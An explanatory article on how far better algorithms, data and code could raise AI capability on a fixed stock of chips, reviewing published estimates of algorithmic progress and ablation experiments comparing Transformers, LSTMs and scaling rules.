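# How much more capability better software could draw from a fixed stock of AI chips

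## What it means to improve AI without new chips

Developers build modern AI systems from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They train each network on thousands of specialised chips, running it over batches of text, images and exercises and correcting the parameters a little after each batch. Over the past decade, the systems have improved partly because developers used more and faster chips, and partly because they learned to get more from each chip through better algorithms, data, training methods and code. Researchers call this second kind of improvement software progress.

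More hardware and better software have nearly always arrived together, so it is hard to tell how far software would go by itself. The question matters because a project cut off from new chips by export controls or a shortage might still pull ahead on software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, add that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking or limiting hardware, and that rapid software progress would soon make such measures outdated.

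The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to high-end chips, is a partial example. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of its model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 30.84 million, or eleven times as many, on the more powerful H100. These figures cover only the final runs and leave out each company's earlier experiments.

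### Effective compute

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. A developer's compute stock is the chips it already has and the number of FLOP they can perform per unit of time. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, expresses how little computation a method needs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training computation that a given level of capability requires, so a method that reaches the same level with half the FLOP has twice the A. Set A to 1 at some reference date, write C for physical FLOP, and effective compute is

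E = A × C

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses the same product. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats better algorithms as having the same effect as adding chips to the fleet.

With a fixed stock, C per year stays constant. A may still grow, and any growth in E then has to come from A.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and its programs use 40% of that capacity for useful work (the utilisation). The chips then perform 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^26 useful FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). All four inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any particular company.

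Suppose A triples every year, which is close to a rate reported in studies of past models. After three years, A is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the same 100-day run on the same chips achieves what would have taken 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods. Running the chips three times as long with the old methods would provide only about 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Run on 100,000 chips | Physical FLOP (C) | Efficiency (A) | Effective compute (E) |
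|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days, old methods | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 300 days, old methods | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 100 days, after three years of tripling efficiency | 3.5 × 10^26 | 27 | 9.3 × 10^27 |

To match the last row without better methods, the developer would have to run the old ones for 2,700 days, more than seven years, because each extra day adds the same amount of computation, while efficiency gains compound. But the longer run needs no discoveries, whereas the factor of 27 assumes three years of successful research, which also uses chips.

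Effective compute is an idealisation, and serial calculations are one of its weak points. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, points out that some calculations in training each have to wait for the result of the one before. Extra chips cannot shorten such a sequence, so a factor of 27 in E is not quite equivalent to a fleet 27 times larger.

### Where software gains come from

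Eth and Davidson define software as essentially everything except the hardware. This includes the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, and the optimiser, the rule by which training corrects the parameters. The move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a change of architecture. The "mixture of experts" in DeepSeek-V3 is another, and it saves arithmetic by sending each piece of text through only part of the network.

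Developers can also get more capability from the same chips by improving their training data. They filter out poor text, adjust the mix of subjects and generate synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent gains, and so calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. The evidence for this is indirect because developers publish little about their data.

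Post-training follows pre-training, the long first phase of training. It consists of shorter rounds in which, for example, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. Eth and Davidson group post-training with prompting and scaffolding, the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work in several steps. They cite an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance in particular domains as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would.

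A model can also do better by using more computation at run time, writing out a long chain of reasoning or making many attempts before it answers. Unlike the other gains, this one takes up more chip time whenever the model is used. A better optimiser reduces the computation needed, but longer reasoning moves part of it from training to use, where it still has to run on the same fixed stock of chips.

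Finally, software can improve through better low-level code, the routines that translate a network's arithmetic into instructions for a chip. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) mentions Nvidia's libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN as examples, and notes that earlier measurements may have missed gains of this kind. Those measurements counted FLOP, and better code may leave the number of FLOP in a training run unchanged while the chips get through them faster. Strictly speaking, raising utilisation from 40% to 60% on the same chips raises C by half, but it is simplest to calculate C at the original 40% and credit the improvement to A. Either way, the gain is limited, because perfect code could improve on 40% utilisation by at most a factor of 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that code running at half its possible efficiency can improve only twofold, whereas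 other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

### Three uses for the same chips

A developer uses training compute to produce a model, experiment compute to test research ideas outside the final training run, and inference compute to run a trained model. That model may serve customers or work inside the company as automated researchers, meaning running copies of an AI system that do the work of human AI researchers. The figure of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP above holds only if the whole stock is used for training for 100 days, with none for experiments or inference. How best to divide a fixed stock among the three uses is a separate problem.

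Efficiency can improve in one use of chips but not in another. If a developer halves the computation that a model needs to produce its answers, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, but the next training run gets no bigger. Writers also differ in what they mean by "compute". Cunningham and colleagues tie A to training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a developer with a fixed amount of inference compute, and defines efficiency as the amount of research work that each FLOP of inference supplies. On his definition, a model that writes better code at the same computational cost has become more efficient, though many people would say that it has become more capable.

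Training compute can fall while the cost of inference rises. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) compares two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B took roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher in the version that reasons before it answers. But it cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer at about the same cost per token.

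### Catch-up and frontier progress

The Qwen pair is a small example of catch-up progress: the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress means efficiency gains that help to build a model better than any existing one. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a fair example. As Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes, OpenAI used less training compute for it than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, and concentrated on post-training a smaller model; GPT-5 was still the stronger system. (It also reasoned at length before answering, so some of the saving in training reappeared as inference.)

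Catch-up figures are a poor guide to how far a developer with a fixed stock of chips could advance the frontier. The main reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That 3% excludes the teacher's own training, without which nobody could have built DistilBERT with so little compute. Distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but it does not by itself let a developer who has trained models up to, say, 10^25 FLOP surpass the best of them with another 10^25. Scher adds that followers also benefit from simply knowing that something can be done.

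He also mentions, on the other side, that a developer at the frontier may need efficiency gains more than a follower does if extra compute brings less and less there. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that advances at the frontier have come mainly from growth in training compute, and it finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. This finding covers years in which the leading developers could keep buying chips, so it doesn't show what they would have achieved if they had been forced to rely on software.

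Catch-up progress is also much easier to measure than frontier progress. Researchers can measure it from release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, they need to know how an earlier year's methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them at the time. Nobody ran those experiments, so researchers have to extrapolate.

### The same score for less compute, or a higher score for the same

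There are two ways to describe the benefit of a better method. The first is to hold the score fixed and report the compute saved. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that a 2019 network needed 44 times fewer FLOP than the 2012 network AlexNet to recognise images equally well. The second is to hold the compute fixed and report the rise in score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as the much older GPT-3 and, as Epoch AI shows, does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

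The saving is a ratio, so it can be multiplied directly into E. The rise in score is measured in points on a particular test, and equal gains in points can represent very different improvements. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, because the error rate falls about five-hundredfold in the first case and by less than half in the second. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, also notes that "level of performance" may depend on the benchmark, in which case A does too.

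To get from one description to the other, one has to know how performance responds to compute when the method stays the same. This is what a scaling law provides. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard law for a language model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. L₀ is a floor that no amount of training removes. A training run uses about 6ND of compute. Better algorithms multiply the effective values of N and D. If each parameter is now as effective as 1.5 were before, and each token as effective as 2, the run performs as though it had 1.5 × 2 = 3 times the compute, so A = 3.

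*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a simpler form without the floor, in which loss is proportional to E^−α. For the developer whose efficiency has risen 27 times, loss falls by 15% if α is 0.05 and by 28% if α is 0.1. (Both exponents are illustrative.) Converting a fall in loss into a compute gain is even more sensitive to α. A method that halves the loss on the same chips is equivalent to about 1,000 times as much compute if α is 0.1, and about a million times as much if α is 0.05. Calculating the compute gain from the halved loss therefore requires a scaling law.

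The same conversion works for broader measures of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from several benchmarks into one scale, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a system's score on it as a slope k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the slope at about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. At that slope, the 300-day run in the table gains about 7 points over the 100-day run, and the 27-fold improvement in efficiency gains about 21. For comparison, in September 2026 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then in first place, 4 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

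The 21-point figure depends on the estimate of the slope, k. Scher objects that the main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k from just twelve models, all from Meta's Llama families, and that the resulting rate of progress varies enormously with the family used. The calculation also assumes that a given improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the measured gain instead depends strongly on the size of the training run and on the older method chosen for comparison.

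Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with training compute. Epoch AI places the most important of DeepSeek's innovations in this class. For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, such an advantage stops growing once training runs use the whole stock. Much of the evidence about past software progress comes from years in which training runs kept getting bigger, so part of the measured growth in A may have come from the chips.

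## What the record of past models shows

Researchers measure past software progress using a list of published models that gives each model's date, test score and estimated training compute. Scores rose over the years, but so did compute, and the list doesn't record software quality. Researchers therefore usually use statistical methods to estimate how much of the improvement extra compute and data would have produced anyway, and attribute the rest to software.

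### Separating software from scale

Hernandez and Brown avoided the problem by choosing one level of accuracy, that of AlexNet, and tracking the compute needed to match it, which halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. But the estimated pace depends on the level chosen. Early designs could have reached an easy target with a little more compute, so later designs appear to save little. If the target is hard, early designs might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it, and nearly all the progress is then attributed to software. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the choice could change the estimated pace about tenfold.

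They instead fitted a single equation to more than a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In this equation, accuracy depends on an index of effective compute, which rises by 0.154 whenever physical compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), and by 0.159 with each calendar year. A year of software progress therefore had about the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. Their published central estimate is slightly lower, with the compute required for a given accuracy halving every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months). The equation has a similar yearly term for data, but its estimated value was too small to distinguish from zero.

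Ho and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They gathered results for more than 400 models, most of them from about 200 papers. For 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they found the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. To keep any one paper from counting too heavily, they used at most three models from each, which removed about 50 more.

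Their equation is the scaling law for loss, with effective values of N and D that grow exponentially with the publication date Y, measured from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = L₀ + (a/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (b/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year is α × α′ and β_year is β × β′. Ho and colleagues left the floor L₀ out of their preferred version, because their data could not pin it down and it made little difference to the rate. The middle term is the loss due to having too few parameters. It shrinks when a developer builds a larger model, at a speed set by α, and it shrinks with the calendar even if the model stays the same size, at a speed set by α_year. The last term does the same for data. The constants a and b differ between the three collections of text, while the exponents and yearly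 rates are common to all of them.

Roughly speaking, models of different sizes from the same year reveal α and β, and models of similar size from different years reveal the yearly terms. The rate of software progress is then a ratio, α′ = α_year/α for parameters and β′ = β_year/β for data. Each rate gives a halving time, ln 2/α′ or ln 2/β′. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up, and the halving time for compute, T, follows from

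1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If, for example, the parameters required halved every 24 months and the data every 12, the compute required would halve every 8.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The version they preferred accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. These figures come from the body of the paper's March 2024 version, whose abstract rounds them to 8 months and 5 to 14 months.

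A halving time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of

2^(12/T)

With T at 8.4 months, the exponent is 1.43 and the yearly factor is 2.7, which later writers usually round to 3. The ends of the interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, correspond to yearly factors of 1.8 and 6.4. Over three years, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 6 at the slower rate and about 260 at the faster one.

### How firm is three times a year?

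The interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months depends on the preferred equation being correct. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-performing versions, the central estimate hardly moved (7.8 months), but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to 1.6 to 256 times a year. Epoch AI, where several of them worked, later recalculated the interval on updated data as 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the same central estimate of about 3. The record therefore supports a central estimate of about 3 times a year, but with wide uncertainty.

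Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better software had the same effect as 22,000 times as much compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. The software figure is extrapolated from many smaller differences. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000 times in their data, which is unsurprising because early researchers are unlikely to have trained their designs on very large amounts of compute. In later small-scale experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for a gain of less than 100 times.

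Ho and colleagues also divided the credit for past improvements between software and scale. The result depends on the order in which one imagines the changes happening, so they averaged over all possible orders, a technique known as the Shapley value. Scale accounted for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%. The share of algorithms was about 41% between a recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, and about 7% between a Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. (In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found a more even split: from AlexNet to the large vision Transformer ViT-H/14, algorithms and compute each contributed about 44%, and data the remaining 12%.)

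Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of software progress had changed at various dates and found no clear slowdown, and if anything a slight acceleration. Software's share of the growth in effective compute fell mainly because developers were adding compute so quickly. The fall therefore does not show that software progress was slowing by the time of GPT-3. The share does not matter for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, since software would have to supply all of the growth in effective compute, whatever its pace.

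A steady exponential may also poorly describe progress that arrives in large steps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer was worth 7.2 times as much compute as the designs it replaced (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI attributes another 8 to 16 months of progress to the Chinchilla scaling laws, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Together, the two ideas were worth between two and a half and three and a half years of progress. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation without any Transformers, their central estimate of the halving time was similar, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that compute requirements were growing, so on this half of the data they could not rule out that there had been no progress at all.

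A more basic objection is to the assumption that everyone publishing in the same year had equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories differ, and that they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with worse methods compensate by using more data, extra data looks less useful than it is. The estimate of β is then too low, and improvements that came from data are attributed to the passage of time. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the bias is in the opposite direction.

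Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. He warns that these figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

He also found a hint that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap suggests that they overstated the rate about ninefold. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, which is equivalent to progress of about 12% a year.

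Whitfill calls this only a first-pass argument, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. But Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, concedes in Epoch AI's essay that the objection may be devastating. A rate as low as 12%, however, seems hard to reconcile with simpler comparisons. Epoch AI compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 and estimates a rate of 2 to 5 times a year, though some of that gain may come from distillation. The objection still leaves the figure of 3 with much weaker support than its confidence interval suggests.

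### Rates from benchmark scores

The data behind these estimates end in 2023 and measure only how well models predict text after pre-training. Studies of newer models use benchmark scores, which also reflect some of the gains from post-training. Models soon reach the top of each benchmark, so individual benchmarks are poor for tracking progress over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two, and is 50% when they are equal. The fit does not use dates or compute. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

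On this scale, capability is k × ln F + b, where F is the training compute and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of the slope k comes from families of Llama models, in which Meta used one recipe at several sizes. Within a family only the compute changes, so better software cannot inflate the slope. The average slope was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding those known to be distilled. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

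The main weakness of the estimate is its sensitivity to k. If compute improves models less than the average slope implies, the estimate rises because software must account for more of the observed improvement and because each unit of improvement converts into a larger multiple of compute. The estimate is 4 times a year using the Llama 2 models, where k is 0.20, and 20 times a year using the Llama 3.1 models, where k is 0.12. Across the model families, the intervals run from 1 to 50 times a year.

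Other reasonable choices change the central figure nearly as much. Estimating k from all models with known compute, whatever their recipe, gives 2.7 times a year. The authors consider this too low, because some of the gains attributed to compute came from better software. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gives 20 times a year. Following the models with the best software for their compute, which are not always the most capable ones, raises the main estimate from 6 to 9.

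Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, chose not to use a model of this kind. For *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, he combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For a given score, such as 30, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then drew a line through these models, and its slope is the rate of catch-up progress at that score. He repeated this for scores at five-point intervals.

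The slopes ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Scher weighted each one by his own judgement of its reliability. He gave the most weight to scores of 20 and 25. He gave less to the lowest scores, because the data contain few weak models from before 2023, and none to scores of 50 and above, because their records covered less than two months. The weighted average was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57 times, which he rounds to 60. This is a halving time of about two months. The unweighted median was 16 times a year, a halving time of about three months.

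Much of the gap between 16 and 57 comes from the line for a score of 45, where compute requirements appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that line, the same weights give about 25. The median is therefore the safer summary, though Scher does not put much trust in either number. After considering other evidence, he settled on an estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

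Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the result, since their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted figure fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overestimates catch-up progress, because developers increasingly train models towards the benchmarks and newer models reason at length before they answer. But he agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up. For one particular score, Scher expected the compute required to fall about twentyfold over the following year, and Shah about thirteenfold.

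In February 2026 Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI. His own best guess for all training, including post-training, was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he said the numbers might change from one day to the next. His review lists another statistical estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, of a factor of 3 a year, with an interval from 2 to 40. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei has access to unpublished results, but others cannot check his guess.

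| Estimate | Models | What the rate measures | Central figure, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Compute needed to match AlexNet | 1.7× | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classifiers, from 2012 | Compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 version | Language models, 2012–2023 | Compute needed for a given loss after pre-training | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× (95%) |
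| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Language models, from 2023 | Compute needed for a given benchmark capability, judged from the most capable undistilled models | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best software | Language models, from 2023 | The same, judged from the models with the best software for their compute | 9× | 3–40× (across model families) |
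| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Language models, 2023–2025 | Least compute that matches a benchmark score already reached | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2–200× (80%, around an overall view of 20×) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Review of earlier estimates | Judgement covering all training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

### Why the rates differ more than tenfold

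Over three years, 2.7 times a year compounds to 20, and 57 times a year to about 185,000. Several things separate the two figures.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. Scher's lines start with the first model to reach each score, and such models often use more compute than they need. Grok 3 is the starting point for a score of 45, and about a week later Anthropic matched it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates used far less compute. Software did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. *A Rosetta Stone* gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolated over a year, that is an improvement by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Ho and colleagues fitted all of their models at once, so no single pair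 could have such an effect on their estimate.

Errors in the compute estimates can also distort the lines. A record-setter is the model with the lowest figure, so if Epoch AI underestimates a model's compute, that model is likely to end up on the line, while most overestimates have no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200 times a year until he corrected a couple of such errors. Many leading developers don't disclose their training compute, which leaves gaps in the record. OpenAI's o1 is missing for this reason, and if it had been included, Grok 3 might never have set the starting point for its score. The compute figures also mostly leave out post-training. This probably matters little for older models, but some recent ones, such as Grok 4, used a lot of it, and the missing compute looks like an efficiency gain.

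Estimates of progress also depend on what is measured. Loss on a fixed body of text measures how well a model predicts everything in it, whereas a benchmark measures only performance on the tasks it includes. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, suggests that Llama 2 probably contains more information than the much newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. Benchmarks rightly leave these topics out. Developers have replaced such material with data aimed at the tasks people care about, which raises benchmark scores more than it improves a model's predictions of text in general. The gain is real for anyone who wants those tasks done, but part of it comes from using the same capacity for different things. A benchmark built around recent tasks, such as the Artificial Analysis index, also makes older models look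 worse than they seemed at the time.

Reasoning models add to the effect because Scher scored them at their highest effort, so gains from their extra inference compute appear in his figures as savings in training compute.

Whether models were labeled as distilled seems to explain little of the gap. Scher included distilled models and the main analysis of *A Rosetta Stone* left them out, but when *A Rosetta Stone* added them back, its central estimate fell slightly, from 6 to 5. Distillation could still explain some of the gap, because developers often don't disclose it and some of the models labeled undistilled may have learned from larger ones.

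Finally, the studies cover different years, and progress may have been faster after 2023, but the data can't establish whether it was. *A Rosetta Stone* produced central estimates from 2.7 to 20 by applying different methods to much the same models, so method alone could account for most of the difference between the studies. Ho is somewhat reassured that several approaches all point to rapid progress, but they are less independent than they look, because he was joint first author of the 2024 study and first author of *A Rosetta Stone*, and Scher relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates.

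The estimates from undistilled models and from pre-training loss are more relevant to progress at the frontier than the catch-up rates are, and their central figures lie between about 3 and 9 times a year. The true rate could still fall outside that range, particularly if Whitfill's objection is strong.

### A record in which compute kept growing

Even a perfectly measured rate of software progress would describe years in which developers kept buying chips. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone* comes nearest to a test with fixed compute. It groups models that took about the same amount of training compute, to within a factor of 1.4 either way, and follows the best model in each group over time. Capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. The paper's main method implies about 0.3. At that pace, software alone would take three and a half years to cover the distance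 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which OpenAI covered in about two and a half with additional compute.

This holds the size of the training run fixed, but not the developer's stock of chips. The team behind a later model of the same size usually had more compute for experiments to find better methods, and larger models to produce synthetic data. The statistical studies cannot remove these advantages because they measure software progress per year, so the yearly rate includes the effects of whatever else grew over time, including the number of researchers and the chips they used for experiments.

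Other fields of computing have a milder version of the same problem. Ho and colleagues describe a test in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. Solvers from 2019, running on hardware from 1999, solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s did on hardware from 2019. The test directly shows what new software can do on an old machine, but not whether programmers who had only old machines would have found the new methods, which is the harder question for a developer cut off from new chips.

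For language models, even the easier half remains uncertain because the record lacks such tests. Whitfill would prefer to resolve this with experiments in which researchers assign the methods and the compute themselves, so that no laboratory's choices determine which methods get the most compute.

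## What retraining old designs shows

Experiments can settle some questions that the record of past models leaves open. Researchers rebuild an old design, train it and a newer one on the same text, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio of the old design's compute to the newer one's is the gain in efficiency.

The main study of this kind is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, published in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They wanted to know which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain implied by the trend Ho and colleagues estimated.

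### Removing one improvement at a time

The researchers began with a Transformer that had modern features but only 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In each test, they replaced one feature with an older counterpart, a procedure known as ablation. They then compared how much compute each version needed to bring the loss down to 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached.

| Feature | Change | Gain in efficiency |
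|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | Applied before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | AdamW instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function, a simple non-linear step inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
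| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the corrections as training goes on | Several common versions | under 1.05× |

Researchers usually assume that the efficiency gains from separate design changes multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a "Retro Transformer" with older versions of four features: the normalisation, positional encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. If the gains measured separately had multiplied, the modern design would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another, so an old part does worse in a new network than in its original one. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

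They found that the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM at a loss of 5.3. They did not test mixture of experts, better data or better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens), and took rough gains of 2, 3 and 1.6 for these from other studies. Together these gains multiply to about 76, and the historical estimate is about 290 times as large.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

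An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must keep whatever it needs from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer instead uses attention, which lets each token draw directly on every earlier one. During training, it can process all the tokens of a passage at once. This keeps the chips busy and saves time, but it doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, so it cannot explain an advantage measured in FLOP. Attention also requires extra computation, because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the length of the text. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, argue that this extra computation outweighs the benefit of attention in small models, and that Transformers overtake LSTMs as parameters and data increase.

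To test whether the advantage grows, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They kept the best loss achieved at each level of compute C, from 10^16 FLOP upwards, and fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = k × C^−α

where 1.9 is their estimate of the floor under the loss. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the Retro Transformer. The two Transformers therefore improve with compute at nearly the same rate, and the refinements since 2017 bring a roughly constant gain. The LSTM improves more slowly.

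The difference between 0.067 and 0.093 looks small, but it compounds. If C is the Transformer's compute, its advantage over an LSTM with the same loss grows in proportion to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

No single number describes the Transformer's advantage, because it grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2017, when the Transformer was invented, gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

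### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a given amount of compute has to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into the size of the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind corrected this rule with a model named Chinchilla. Their rule increases model size and text at about the same rate, so each grows roughly 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. Later work traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the models OpenAI had tested.

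For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute trains a model of 10 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens.

How much compute Kaplan's rule wastes depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for this waste, taking the Chinchilla results as true. At 10^19 FLOP, Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules do about equally well. At 1.3 × 10^22, Kaplan's rule needs 3.7 times as much compute for the same result, and at 10^24 the formula gives about 18 times. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule they used.

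### Extending the curves to 2023

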